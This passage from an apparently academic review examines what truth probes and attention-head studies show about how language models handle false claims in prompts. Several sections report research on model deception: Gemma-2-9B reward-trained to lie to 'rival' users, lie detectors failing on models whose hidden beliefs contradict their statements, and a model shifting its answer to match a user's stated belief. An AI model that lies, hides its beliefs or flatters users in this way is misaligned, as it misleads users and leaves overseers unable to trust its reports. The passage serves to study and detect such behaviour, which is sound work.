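E3 is based on the assumption that the model accepts what the prompt says. If the prompt denies a premise that would have supported the hypothesis, the hypothesis shouldn't become more probable, so any rise counts as an error. A high E3 therefore means that the score doesn't follow what the prompt asserts. E4 is based on the opposite assumption, that the model relies on its own view of the premise. Affirming and denying the premise should then change the score equally, so any difference counts as an error, and a high E4 means that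 the score does follow the prompt.

Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 with no premise, 0.8 after the affirmed premise and 0.6 after the denied one (*p*₋). E3 is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, and E4 is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. They add up to 1 whenever *p*₋ lies between the other two, and no probe can get 0 on both.

Schouten and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, using examples with affirmed premises. For science hypotheses that the premises supported, the probe's average probability was 0.50 with no premise, 0.92 after affirmed premises and 0.60 after denied ones. E3 was 0.08 and E4 was 1.16, so the probe's output mostly followed the prompt. The premises are true and the model may well have learned them in training, so each denial is a small conflict between the prompt and the model's knowledge.

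The results for the pictures were nearly the opposite. The probability rose from 0.51 to 0.90 after an affirmed premise and to 0.81 after a denied one, with an E3 of 0.79 and an E4 of 0.28. The mention of children playing in water probably raised the score for wet children whether the premise was affirmed or denied. The two scores would normally indicate that the model relied on its own estimate of whether the premise was true, but it was not given the picture and so had little basis for one.

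Irrelevant text also changed the scores. In probes trained without premises, random characters in place of a premise often shifted the score about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this effect. If a score changes after the travel guide, we therefore need to compare that change with the change after unrelated text, as with GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence.

Schouten and colleagues found no layer in Llama-2-7B where the model had recognised a fact but not yet taken the context into account. Wherever a probe was accurate, premises affected its score. They also compared two versions of OLMo-7B and found that the later layers of the instruction-tuned one followed the prompt's assertions more closely. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation. But instruction tuning also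 trains a model to do what the prompt asks, so a score that tracked the answer the task requires would change in the same way.

In their last experiment, a causal intervention on Llama-2-13B, the researchers pushed the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along the probe's direction in layers 8 to 14. Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and hypotheses that contradicted it became more probable. So the model's later computation uses this direction, or something closely tied to it, to evaluate the next sentence. Revision and supposition would both predict this effect, but copying words alone would not. The researchers measured the change in the hypothesis's score, not in the model's answers.

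### How far context turns a truth vector

The direction might itself change when the prompt contains a passage. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this for individual statements in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement they recorded one activation labelled true and one labelled false, and called the difference between the two the truth vector:

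*v* = *a*(true) − *a*(false).

They computed it once with a context passage, *v*_c, and once without, *v*_n. The angle θ between the two vectors shows how far the context turned the truth vector, and the ratio of their squared lengths shows whether the context pushed the true and false activations further apart:

cos θ = (*v*_c · *v*_n) / (|*v*_c| |*v*_n|), ratio = |*v*_c|² / |*v*_n|².

If *v*_n were (2, 0) and *v*_c were (2, 2), the context would have turned the vector by 45 degrees and doubled its squared length.

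In the early layers the two vectors were almost at right angles, as unrelated vectors usually are in a space with thousands of dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B the angle started to fall around layer 9, was smallest near layer 15, and then levelled off for most data sets. When the passage contradicted what a model was likely to have learned, the angle was larger than when the passage agreed, and in three of the four models it grew again in the later layers. In Llama's final layer, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did.

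The labels don't support the conclusion that a conflict changes the model's representation of truth. Adarsh and colleagues got two activations for each statement by instructing the model to write one completion supporting it and another refuting it. They labelled as true whichever completion matched the facts, and kept only statements for which the model followed all its instructions. They took each activation just before the completion began, after the prompt had specified which side to argue.

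Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for one statement, both with and without the passage, would change the sign of both vectors. Their lengths would stay the same, and so would their dot product, since (−*v*_c) · (−*v*_n) equals *v*_c · *v*_n. The angle between the vectors and the ratio of their lengths therefore don't depend on which completion is true. These two measures describe how context changes the difference between being told to support a claim and being told to refute it, which is closer to the answer the task calls for than to truth.

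### When the true answer and the required answer coincide

Jayabahu used a game to make this kind of confusion precise. A system prompt gives the model a secret value, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The prompt also includes a code that assigns one letter to 0 and another to 1. The code is redrawn for every trial, so the required answer doesn't always go with the same letter.

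Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on trials with allies, where the model should be honest.

1. With an ally, the required answer is the true value. When the flag is 1 both labels are 1, and when it is 0 both are 0.
2. A researcher who wanted a probe for the required answer would use the same activations and the same labels, and would get the same probe.
3. With a rival, the required answer is the opposite of the true value, so every 1 in one set of labels is a 0 in the other.
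4. Swapping the labels has the same effect as reversing the sign of every score, so it turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*.
5. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the required answer must therefore add up to 1.

For example, suppose the probe scores two rival trials with flag 1 at 0.2 and 0.6, and two with flag 0 at 0.5 and 0.9. There are four ways to pair a flag-1 trial with a flag-0 trial. As a truth probe, it ranks only one of these pairs correctly (0.6 above 0.5), so its AUROC is 0.25. As a probe for the required answer, it ranks the other three correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

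Jayabahu calls the complete agreement in step 1 perfect aliasing. Two labels are aliased when they agree on every training example, so the training data can't show which one the probe has learned. In that case, a truth probe that scores close to 0 on deceptive trials is also an excellent probe for the required answer, and its low score doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

Jayabahu tested this on Gemma-2-9B. He rewarded the model for honesty towards allies and for lying to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial he evaluated. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the true value was still recoverable from them.

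The second probe couldn't have reached that score using a weighted sum of the required answer and the user's role, because the true value equals the required answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival. But the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials. Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers of examples, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

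Aliasing makes it unclear what a probe measures, but interpreting the probe as a measure of truth isn't always wrong. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag's value. In those models, probes fitted on ally trials had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials.

A probe trained on plain facts has the same problem in the Eiffel Tower case, because without a passage, the true city is also the city the question calls for.

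Training a probe on prompts with and without altered passages would show whether it can still recover the true city after the model reads the guide, but not which city the model believes the tower is in. This is because researchers can label a statement as true in the world or true in the passage, but they can't label it by what the model believes.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney used the models' written reasoning to verify these beliefs, which also carried over to tasks the models hadn't seen before. On models that were only prompted to lie, all the detectors improved with model capability. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82,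 partly because the same reasoning had been used to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### One frozen probe or a new one for each prompt

Researchers who compare prompts also have to decide whether to refit the probe on activations recorded under each new prompt or freeze the direction they found under an earlier one.

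Jayabahu compared frozen and refitted probes on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights the same and using 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. He fitted the frozen probe on one version and used it on the other 14. Its AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while those of the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On the trials where a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080, the frozen probe had one of 0.986, though both had classified held-out ally trials perfectly.

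This can happen because many directions separate the ally trials equally well but can rank the rival trials in opposite orders. A small change in the prompt can change which direction the fitting picks. A researcher with only the refitted probes might have reported that one wording of the instruction had reversed the model's representation of truth.

A frozen probe can also mislead, because its score can fall when the model represents the same information along a different direction. In another version of the game, the prompt states a rule and two quantities, and the model has to work out the secret value from them. When Jayabahu applied a frozen probe from the original game to this version, its AUROC fell to 0.282, but refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the information was still available. Likewise, a frozen probe's score could drop after a travel guide because the model represents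 the location differently, even if its belief hasn't changed.

### Recoverable but perhaps not used

The main limit on Jayabahu's result is that the prompt states the secret value, so a probe that recovers it could be reading a copy carried forward from the prompt. In a knowledge conflict, the passage gives a false answer, and the model can get the true one only from its weights. The game therefore doesn't show that parametric knowledge survives a contradicting passage.

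The version with a rule and two quantities partly addresses this, because the prompt never states the value. In Gemma-2-9B with an instruction to deceive, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas in the original game a probe could read the value by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the value rather than just copying it. But models lied much less reliably in this version. Gemma deceived rivals in about 55 percent of trials in one run, and three attempts at reward training failed to produce a model that lied only to rivals.

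To test whether the model uses the recovered value, Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma by adding the direction from the more accurate probe, fitted on both kinds of trial, to its activations. This made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In the instructed Gemma, the same kind of direction varied the rate of truthful answers between 37 and 52 percent on trials where the flag was 1. The direction from the less accurate probe, fitted only on ally trials, had a larger effect, varying the rate between 16 and 93 percent.

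A stronger push raised truthful answers to 57 percent on such trials in a reward-trained Qwen model. However, every trial got the same push, which might simply have made the model more likely to answer "1". The results are consistent with either such a bias or the model using what it represents about the flag.

### Truth in a story and other kinds of truth

The claim "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in *The Lord of the Rings* but describes no real event. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) covers five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, ethical judgements and fictional truths like this one. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. A direction learned from facts about the real world can therefore rank true claims about Middle-earth above false ones.

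A high truth score for "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" fits the idea that the model represents supposed and believed claims in the same way. We would also expect a high score if the model read the sentence as short for "In the novel, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which it can believe outright. A score that tracked likelihood would be high too, since the sentence repeats a familiar story. None of these explanations requires the model to believe that Frodo existed, so a high truth score alone can't show a belief about the actual world.

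The same probes failed on two data sets in which honesty and literal truth differed, with AUROCs of only about 0.55. In one, the model had changed its answer to match a user's stated belief. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because those statements went against the user's request. On this second data set, a probe that tracked literal truth would have scored close to 0 and one that tracked the requested answer close to 1, so a result near 0.5 fits neither.

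A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues also repeatedly fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another. They found several perpendicular directions that each worked for every kind of truth. After removing those, they found directions that each worked for only one kind. So when a probe fails on a new kind of statement, it may have learned a narrow direction even though a broader one was available.

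The broad directions were again better for reading than for steering. Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B along various directions while it answered factual questions. Narrow directions multiplied the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's by about 1.05 on average, while a general direction multiplied it by about 0.93. Both effects are small, and the general direction made the model slightly less accurate.

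Their study also gives a reason to interpret angles cautiously. Activations in the 70B model have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 of them. The ordinary angle between two probe directions accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how well one probe did on another's data. When the researchers gave more weight to the dimensions along which the activations vary most, this rose to 98 percent. Adarsh and colleagues measured ordinary angles between differences in activations, not between probes, but a large angle there could also come partly from dimensions along which the activations hardly vary.

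### When answers change and probe verdicts don't

An experiment on 21 models seems to show that their beliefs persist while their answers change. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) put 100 statements before a question about whether a different, true statement was correct. Some of the added statements were fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

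The researchers counted a retraction when a model accepted a true statement without the added text but not with it. For statements about cities, the typical model retracted 51 to 53 percent after the invented names and 17 to 27 percent after the fictional ones. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar material is more destabilising than familiar fiction.

The researchers ran a parallel test with probes, and the retraction rates stayed below 8 percent in every subject area. They relabelled fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the probe on activations from isolated statements, and checked whether it still classified the 100 true statements as true. The models never read those statements as context, so the low rates show only that the boundary the probe learned was robust to the new labels. The test did not measure what happened inside the models that changed their answers,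 so it cannot show whether they kept their beliefs while doing so, which would be strong evidence of compliance.

The changed answers are poor examples of belief revision too. A claim about Norminsk is no evidence against the claim that Surat is in India. The models could choose "true", "false" or "neither true nor false", and either of the last two counted as a retraction. After 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model might pick "neither" because that answer seems to fit the task.

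### Why a model would represent truth at all

A system trained to predict text has to predict both true and false statements. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that separating the two helps with prediction because false statements tend to appear together. After a claim that the Moon landing was a hoax, for example, a text is more likely to include a claim that the Earth is flat. In a collection of annotated news articles, they found that two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance.

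They studied the effect in a very small transformer. Each training text had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that ignores the first pair can't do better than give the second correct attribute a probability of about ρ. A model that recognises whether the first pair is true can adjust its prediction, which with many possible attributes reduces its average error by

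H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

If half the texts are true, this saves one bit per prediction. If 99 percent are true, it saves only about 0.08 bits, but the model still learned to do it. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training. A direction separating true from false texts appeared after about 7,500 batches, around the time the model became less confident about correct attributes in false texts.

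The small transformer stores the attribute that usually follows each subject. When the attribute in the text matches the stored one, the contributions from subject and attribute partly cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. The network then rescales every vector to the same length. This enlarges the rest of a shortened vector, including the prediction for the next attribute, so the model becomes more confident after a true pair than after a false one. The mechanism doesn't require a concept of truth. "True" here means "most frequent in training", so the model would encode a mistake as true if most of the training texts repeated it.

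Ravfogel and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B, though they don't expect full-sized models to use the same mechanism. The correct ending to a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the activations towards "true" at layer 11 tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences.

On this account, a truth probe partly measures the model's estimate of how reliable the text is. If so, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would register as false and mark the travel guide as unreliable, making the model less likely to continue it with correct facts about anything, including the capital of Peru. A model that had revised its belief about the tower would still expect the guide to give Lima as the capital.

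## Why knowledge-conflict experiments can be read in more than one way

In much of the research on what happens inside a model during a knowledge conflict, the prompt contains a false statement followed by a question about the same fact. Researchers record whether the model gives the false answer or the one it learned in training, then look for the parts of the network that favour each. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, did this with world capitals. One of their prompts contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital.

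The first sentence of the prompt could be testimony, in which someone reports what they take to be a fact, a stipulation, like the opening of a logic puzzle, or an instruction about which answer to give. Testimony from a reliable speaker calls for revision, a stipulation calls for supposition, and an instruction calls for compliance. "London" is a sensible answer in all three cases, and the prompt doesn't show which one applies. Yu and colleagues call the task "ambiguous", because the model could either give the answer it knows or overwrite it.

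### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B, an older and fairly small model, and paired countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts. The model gave the false capital 26 percent of the time and the true one 43 percent of the time. To see which attention heads influenced the choice, the researchers used the fact that the final vector at the end of the prompt is a sum of what every component has added to it. One head's contribution to the choice is therefore

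d = h · (u_London − u_Warsaw),

where h is the vector the head adds, and u_London and u_Warsaw are the vectors that the network's final step uses to score the two cities. A head that adds 0.5 to the score of "London" and 2.0 to the score of "Warsaw" has a d of −1.5. Yu and colleagues called heads that consistently favoured the remembered answer memory heads, and heads that favoured the answer in the prompt in-context heads.

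They then multiplied the output of a single memory head by −0.7, so that it worked against the remembered capital. False answers rose from 26 to 86 percent, and true ones fell from 43 to 4 percent. Strengthening the same head had a smaller opposite effect, raising true answers only to 50 percent.

Two 2024 studies developed this account. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) described the conflict as a competition between a mechanism that recalls facts and one that repeats the context. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) located memory heads and context heads in the later layers and removed one group or the other to control which source a model used. It reported gains of 44.0 percent in the use of internal memory and 38.5 percent in the use of the context.

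Turning down a memory head should produce more "London" answers whether the model is revising its belief, supposing or only copying. If it is revising its belief, it weighs the statement against what it learned, so a weaker "Warsaw" would lead it to accept the statement more often. The father would likewise have believed his neighbour more readily if ferries were often cancelled. If the model is supposing, it has to set "Warsaw" aside to answer within the frame, and a head that keeps supplying "Warsaw" makes that harder. If it is only copying, "London" just has to score higher than "Warsaw", and turning down the head lowers the score for "Warsaw".

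Yu and colleagues also examined the memory head's weights. They found that it promoted words related to geography, and concluded that it didn't represent anything as abstract as truthfulness. With the same settings, the head failed to control answers on a broader set of facts about products, people and dates. If the head mainly supplies place names, studying it can show us where a model gets "Warsaw", but not what attitude the model takes towards the claim about London.

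One of their behavioural results helps to separate the accounts. The models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training data, and larger models gave it more often overall. This would fit belief revision, since a model should need more evidence to give up a well-supported belief. It would also fit copying, since the copied answer would have to compete with a stronger alternative. But an ideal supposer who takes it as given that London is the capital of Poland should answer "London" however sure she is about Warsaw. So when the models gave the true capital, they were either not supposing or supposing badly.

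In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models and found that this pattern is common but not universal. Larger models generally relied more on memory. The effect of a country's frequency appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models and was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest. When tested without any false statement in the prompt, the smaller Pythia models couldn't say who wrote any of the books in one set of questions. So when these models answered with the author named in the prompt, they had no known answer to override.

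### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles of memory heads and context heads depend on the prompt. If these roles were fixed, researchers could use the heads' activity to tell where an answer came from. Their dataset, ParaConflict, pairs each question with either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph that supports the same falsehood.

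Researchers set the output of one attention head at a time to zero in Gemma-2B and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 after a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 after a coherent paragraph. Of the four heads whose removal most raised that probability after a single sentence, two had the opposite effect after a paragraph. The effects weren't additive either. After a coherent paragraph, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. The best three interventions together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

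The specialisation may also be weaker in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised.

Replacing the single sentence with a coherent paragraph raised the probability of the context's answer in all 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, by a median of 0.19. Persuasion, or belief revision, predicts this if the paragraph provides more evidence. Supposition also predicts it, because a longer passage describes the supposed situation more fully. Compliance predicts it too, because a paragraph followed by a question looks more like a reading exercise and may repeat the answer several times.

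Fouilhé and colleagues also put about 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 percent. Neither revision nor supposition explains the increase well, because the text gives no evidence about the capital of Poland and adds nothing to a story in which London is the capital. A model that treated the longer prompt as more of a reading exercise might behave this way. But the same text had mixed effects in other model families, and lowered the share by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 points in Ministral models, so we can't assume that a longer prompt generally makes models more likely to follow the context.

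### Recalling a fact or suppressing a copy

The early studies didn't show how a "factual" head makes the true answer more likely. The head might detect that the statement in the prompt is false and suppress it, which would suggest that the model hadn't accepted the statement. Or it might suppress any word that has already appeared.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two explanations in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by putting true statements in the prompt. Strengthening the factual heads could then make the model less likely to give the correct answer, which supports the second explanation, that the heads suppress copying in general. So when such a head lowers the score of a false answer, we can't conclude that the model has detected the falsehood.

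*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) describes another mechanism that limits copying from the context, a small group of "entropy neurons" in the last layer. Disabling them in the model Phi-1.5 had only a small effect. Copies of the context replaced 2.5 percent of the answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory, and 0.4 percent of the answers that had come from memory.

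Campregher and colleagues also varied how the prompt presents the false claim. The prompts that Ortu and colleagues had used begin with "Redefine", as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian", and then repeat the sentence without its last word. Read literally, "Redefine" introduces a stipulation. Campregher and colleagues replaced it with other openings, including "This is true", "Pretend the following is true" and "Repeat", which correspond fairly closely to testimony, stipulation and instruction.

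In GPT-2, the important heads supported the same answers whatever the opening, though the strength of their effects varied somewhat. Copying predicts this, because the word to copy stays the same. But revision and supposition don't clearly predict a different result, since they lead to the same answer inside the frame. A model could represent the difference between them elsewhere in the network while these heads processed only the words. GPT-2 is also very small and predates routine instruction training, so it may not have distinguished the openings at all.

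### One direction that selects the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for an internal state that determines whether a model answers from the context or from its prior knowledge. They gave a model a false claim as context, a question, and an explicit instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it usually followed both instructions correctly. Then they searched layer 16 for a single direction along which swapping the model's activation values between the two versions of a prompt would swap the answers.

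Once they had found this direction, they could remove the instruction and set the position by hand. If h is the state at the last token and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the altered state is

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c u.

The middle term removes h's component along u, and the last term replaces it with a chosen value c. The model should follow the context when c = 6 and its memory when c = −6. The part of h perpendicular to u stays the same.

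Minder and colleagues counted a success only if the model gave the context's answer at one setting and the remembered answer at the other. The fine-tuned model did this for 83 percent of questions, compared with 95 percent when the prompt included the instruction. The same direction worked for 73 percent of questions in the instruction-tuned model before they fine-tuned it. They also found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

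One number controls the choice, but it could represent several things. It could be how far the model trusts the context, which would affect revision. It could be whether the question falls inside or outside a frame, since "only listen to the context" is a natural way to ask for an answer within a supposition. It could also be which of two answers the user has requested. The prompt pairs that defined the direction differed only in the instruction, which changed all three at once, so the intervention has the same aliasing problem as truth probes.

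The timing doesn't help much either in telling whether the model revised its belief, because the instruction came after the false claim, so any model that followed it had to choose a source late. Replacing what the attention heads add at the last token in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the source, while the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. So the model seems to select a source before it produces the answer. A reader who had changed her mind on reading the claim wouldn't need to select a source later unless the task required it, as it did here.

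Minder and colleagues found that their methods worked better when the context stated the answer outright than when the model had to reason from it. For instance, a context could state that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, or it could state only that 5 + 1 = 8, so that the model has to work out that (5 + 1)/2 is now 4. Difficulty with the second kind suggests copying, since someone who believed or supposed that 5 + 1 = 8 should be able to divide 8 by 2. But the direction also worked on questions that needed an extra step, such as finding the country of a city that the prompt places in the same country as London, so copying alone doesn't explain everything the direction controls.

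Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a steering vector from a different contrast. One set of sentences stated a false answer directly, such as that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas, when it is in Antarctica. The other set mentioned the false answer only in an unrelated remark, such as a sentence about the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The vector was the average activation for the unrelated remarks minus the average for the direct claims.

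Adding the vector at a strength of 30 made models ignore a false claim and recall the true answer. Subtracting it at a strength of 3 made them copy from a remark they normally ignored. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce, because it took a tenth of the strength and worked from several positions in the prompt. But inducing recall succeeded more often. On one set of questions, Gemma2-2B recalled the true answer in up to 66 percent of cases with the vector added and copied the false one in up to 34 percent with it subtracted.

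Farahani and colleagues gave the model instructions that included the line "Copy the minimal exact answer span from context if present". If the context had no clear answer, the model was to use its own knowledge. A model that followed these instructions would copy every direct claim, whether or not it believed any of them, so compliance is the simplest explanation for the copying observed before any steering. If the model was complying, the steering vector might work by changing whether it registers a sentence as relevant to the question. This effect doesn't favour one account over the others, because a model that believed the testimony or was working within a story would also need to judge relevance.

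### The wording of the claim and the question

The standard prompt would be less of a problem if models treated a false claim in much the same way however a user expressed it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, show that they don't. They wrote 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each and tested models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. After each claim, they asked about the true answer and the false one separately. They counted the model as following the context only if it answered "no" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "yes" to "Is London the capital of France?". Their main measure is

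following rate = C / (C + M),

where C is the number of cases in which the model followed the context and M the number in which it kept to its memory. If a model followed the claim in 30 cases, kept to its memory in 60 and gave mixed answers in 10, its rate would be 30/90, or about 0.33.

Averaged over 16 models, appeals to authority ranked significantly above chance, and hedged claims such as "The capital of France might be London" ranked below it. Belief revision predicts this, since an appeal to authority is better evidence than a hedged claim. But sentences that began with "Suppose" and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" also ranked high, and a request to suppose something is no evidence for it. These models therefore seem to respond to testimony, stipulations and commands, and a bare "The capital of France is London" could work as any of the three.

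Du and colleagues call the high-ranking wordings more persuasive and treat following a claim as accepting it. This is misleading for suppositions, because "yes" is the right answer under the supposition whether or not the claim has persuaded anyone. Counterfactuals raise the opposite problem, because accepting one need not change the answer. One example in the study is that London would be the capital of France if Berlin weren't the capital of Germany. A reader could accept this completely and still answer "Paris", because Berlin is the capital of Germany. The low rank of counterfactuals may just show that models interpreted them correctly.

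The wording of the question also affects the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and changed only how the prompt asked for the capital. In Qwen3-14B, the share of remembered answers differed by 95 percentage points between a question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", although their summary gives the largest such difference as 80 points. Neither format contains evidence about the capital, so a change of belief can't explain the gap by itself. The wording may have changed whether the model answered as if the false statement were true, or which answer the prompt seemed to call for.

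Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the task a model had to do with the same conflicting passage. They first identified questions that a model consistently answered the same way. Then they gave it a passage that supported its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One question was about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A model might answer that it was a boulder. A plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one is a dance party.

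The contradictions made little difference when the task was to extract a sentence from the passage. A model could copy the sentence about the dance party just as the typist copied "31 June". Contradictions did lower accuracy when models had to answer questions from the passage alone. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd contradictions than with passages that agreed with its prior knowledge. That knowledge affected its answers even though the instructions were to set it aside.

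In the opposite task, models had to ignore the passage and rely on their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7 percent when the passage contradicted it plausibly. Sun and colleagues treat the lower scores as failures to ignore a distraction.

The model may also have revised its belief. A person whose mind was changed by a passage will give her new view when asked for her own, and a plausible passage about gravity will convince her more easily than an implausible one about a dance party. An obedient model would have done the opposite of what this one did, since the instructions told it not to use the passage. Many of the plausible passages also came from real sources on questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a change of view could have been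 reasonable. This is better evidence of revision than a false answer to the standard prompt. But it is also consistent with a model that can't reliably stop answering as if the passage were true, especially when the passage is believable.

### How strongly can we decode "New York"?

The studies so far mostly examined one step of computation, just before the answer. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) instead followed two competing answers while a model reasoned in writing. They did this to test a proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to form beliefs and act on them. They claim to have measured beliefs, but they don't claim that the models are conscious.

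Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues open with a prompt that attributes to the BBC the claim that the capital of France is New York, and then asks for the capital of France. The model writes out its reasoning for perhaps a hundred tokens, then writes "Final answer:" and a city. The researchers treat the internal representations of "Paris" and "New York" as competing beliefs and the final answer as an action. They tested Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B on questions that each model could answer correctly when the prompt contained no false claim.

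Their score, called belief dominance, measures how easily a name can be decoded from the model's states:

1. They take the state at one layer and one position in the model's reasoning.
2. They start a separate run of the same model on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and replace the state of "x" with the saved one.
3. The model continues this text. They repeat the step at several layers of the second run.
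4. If "New York" appears in any of the continuations, the state scores 1 for "New York". Otherwise it scores 0.
5. The average over layers and positions is the belief dominance of "New York".

The main results cover a range of middle to upper layers and only those positions where at least one of the two answers could be decoded. Llama's range has 20 layers, so ten positions would provide 200 states. If "Paris" could be decoded from 50 of them and "New York" from 120, their scores would be 0.25 and 0.60. Paris minus New York would then be −0.35, and a negative value means that the false answer can be decoded from more states than the true one.

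The prompts varied the source of the false claim and the instructions about what to do with it. The table gives the median difference for each version.

| What precedes the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer, such as "Ankara is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
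| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A neutral mention of the false answer had a much smaller effect than the claim, so the score doesn't just reflect the word's presence in the prompt. The score also moved further towards the false answer when the source was Britannica than when it was Reddit, as revision requires. But in both models the instructions made more difference than the source. An instruction about whom to obey is not evidence about where a network premiered or who made a car. It is unclear whether the second instruction is about obedience, because an "authoritative" user could be one who is usually right or one whose word the model must follow. The phrase "regardless of any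 internal knowledge" suggests the latter.

### Three explanations of the same score

The decoded "New York" might be a belief. If so, the model takes New York to be the capital of France, at least for the conversation, and a better source strengthens this belief.

It might instead be a hypothesis under discussion, since a model has to represent a claim to weigh it. In an example from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the model notes that the user claims the capital is New York, that it knows the capital is Paris, and that an encyclopedia is nevertheless a reliable source. "New York" would be decodable from parts of this passage even if the model finally rejected it, and a claim from Britannica deserves a longer discussion than one from Reddit. The researchers average over the whole reasoning, which keeps a passing mention or denial from counting for much, but a model can also consider a hypothesis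 at length without believing it.

The score might instead reflect a planned output. A model that is going to write "New York" at the end could carry the name through its reasoning without representing it as the true answer. That would explain why an instruction to defer to the user had a large effect. Leaving out the final token before the answer hardly changed the results, so the score doesn't depend on that token alone, but a plan could have formed much earlier.

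The decoding method can't distinguish these, because it recovers only a name, not a claim. The prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x" elicits a description. If the model then describes New York as a large city in the United States, the state scores 1, even though the text doesn't connect New York with France.

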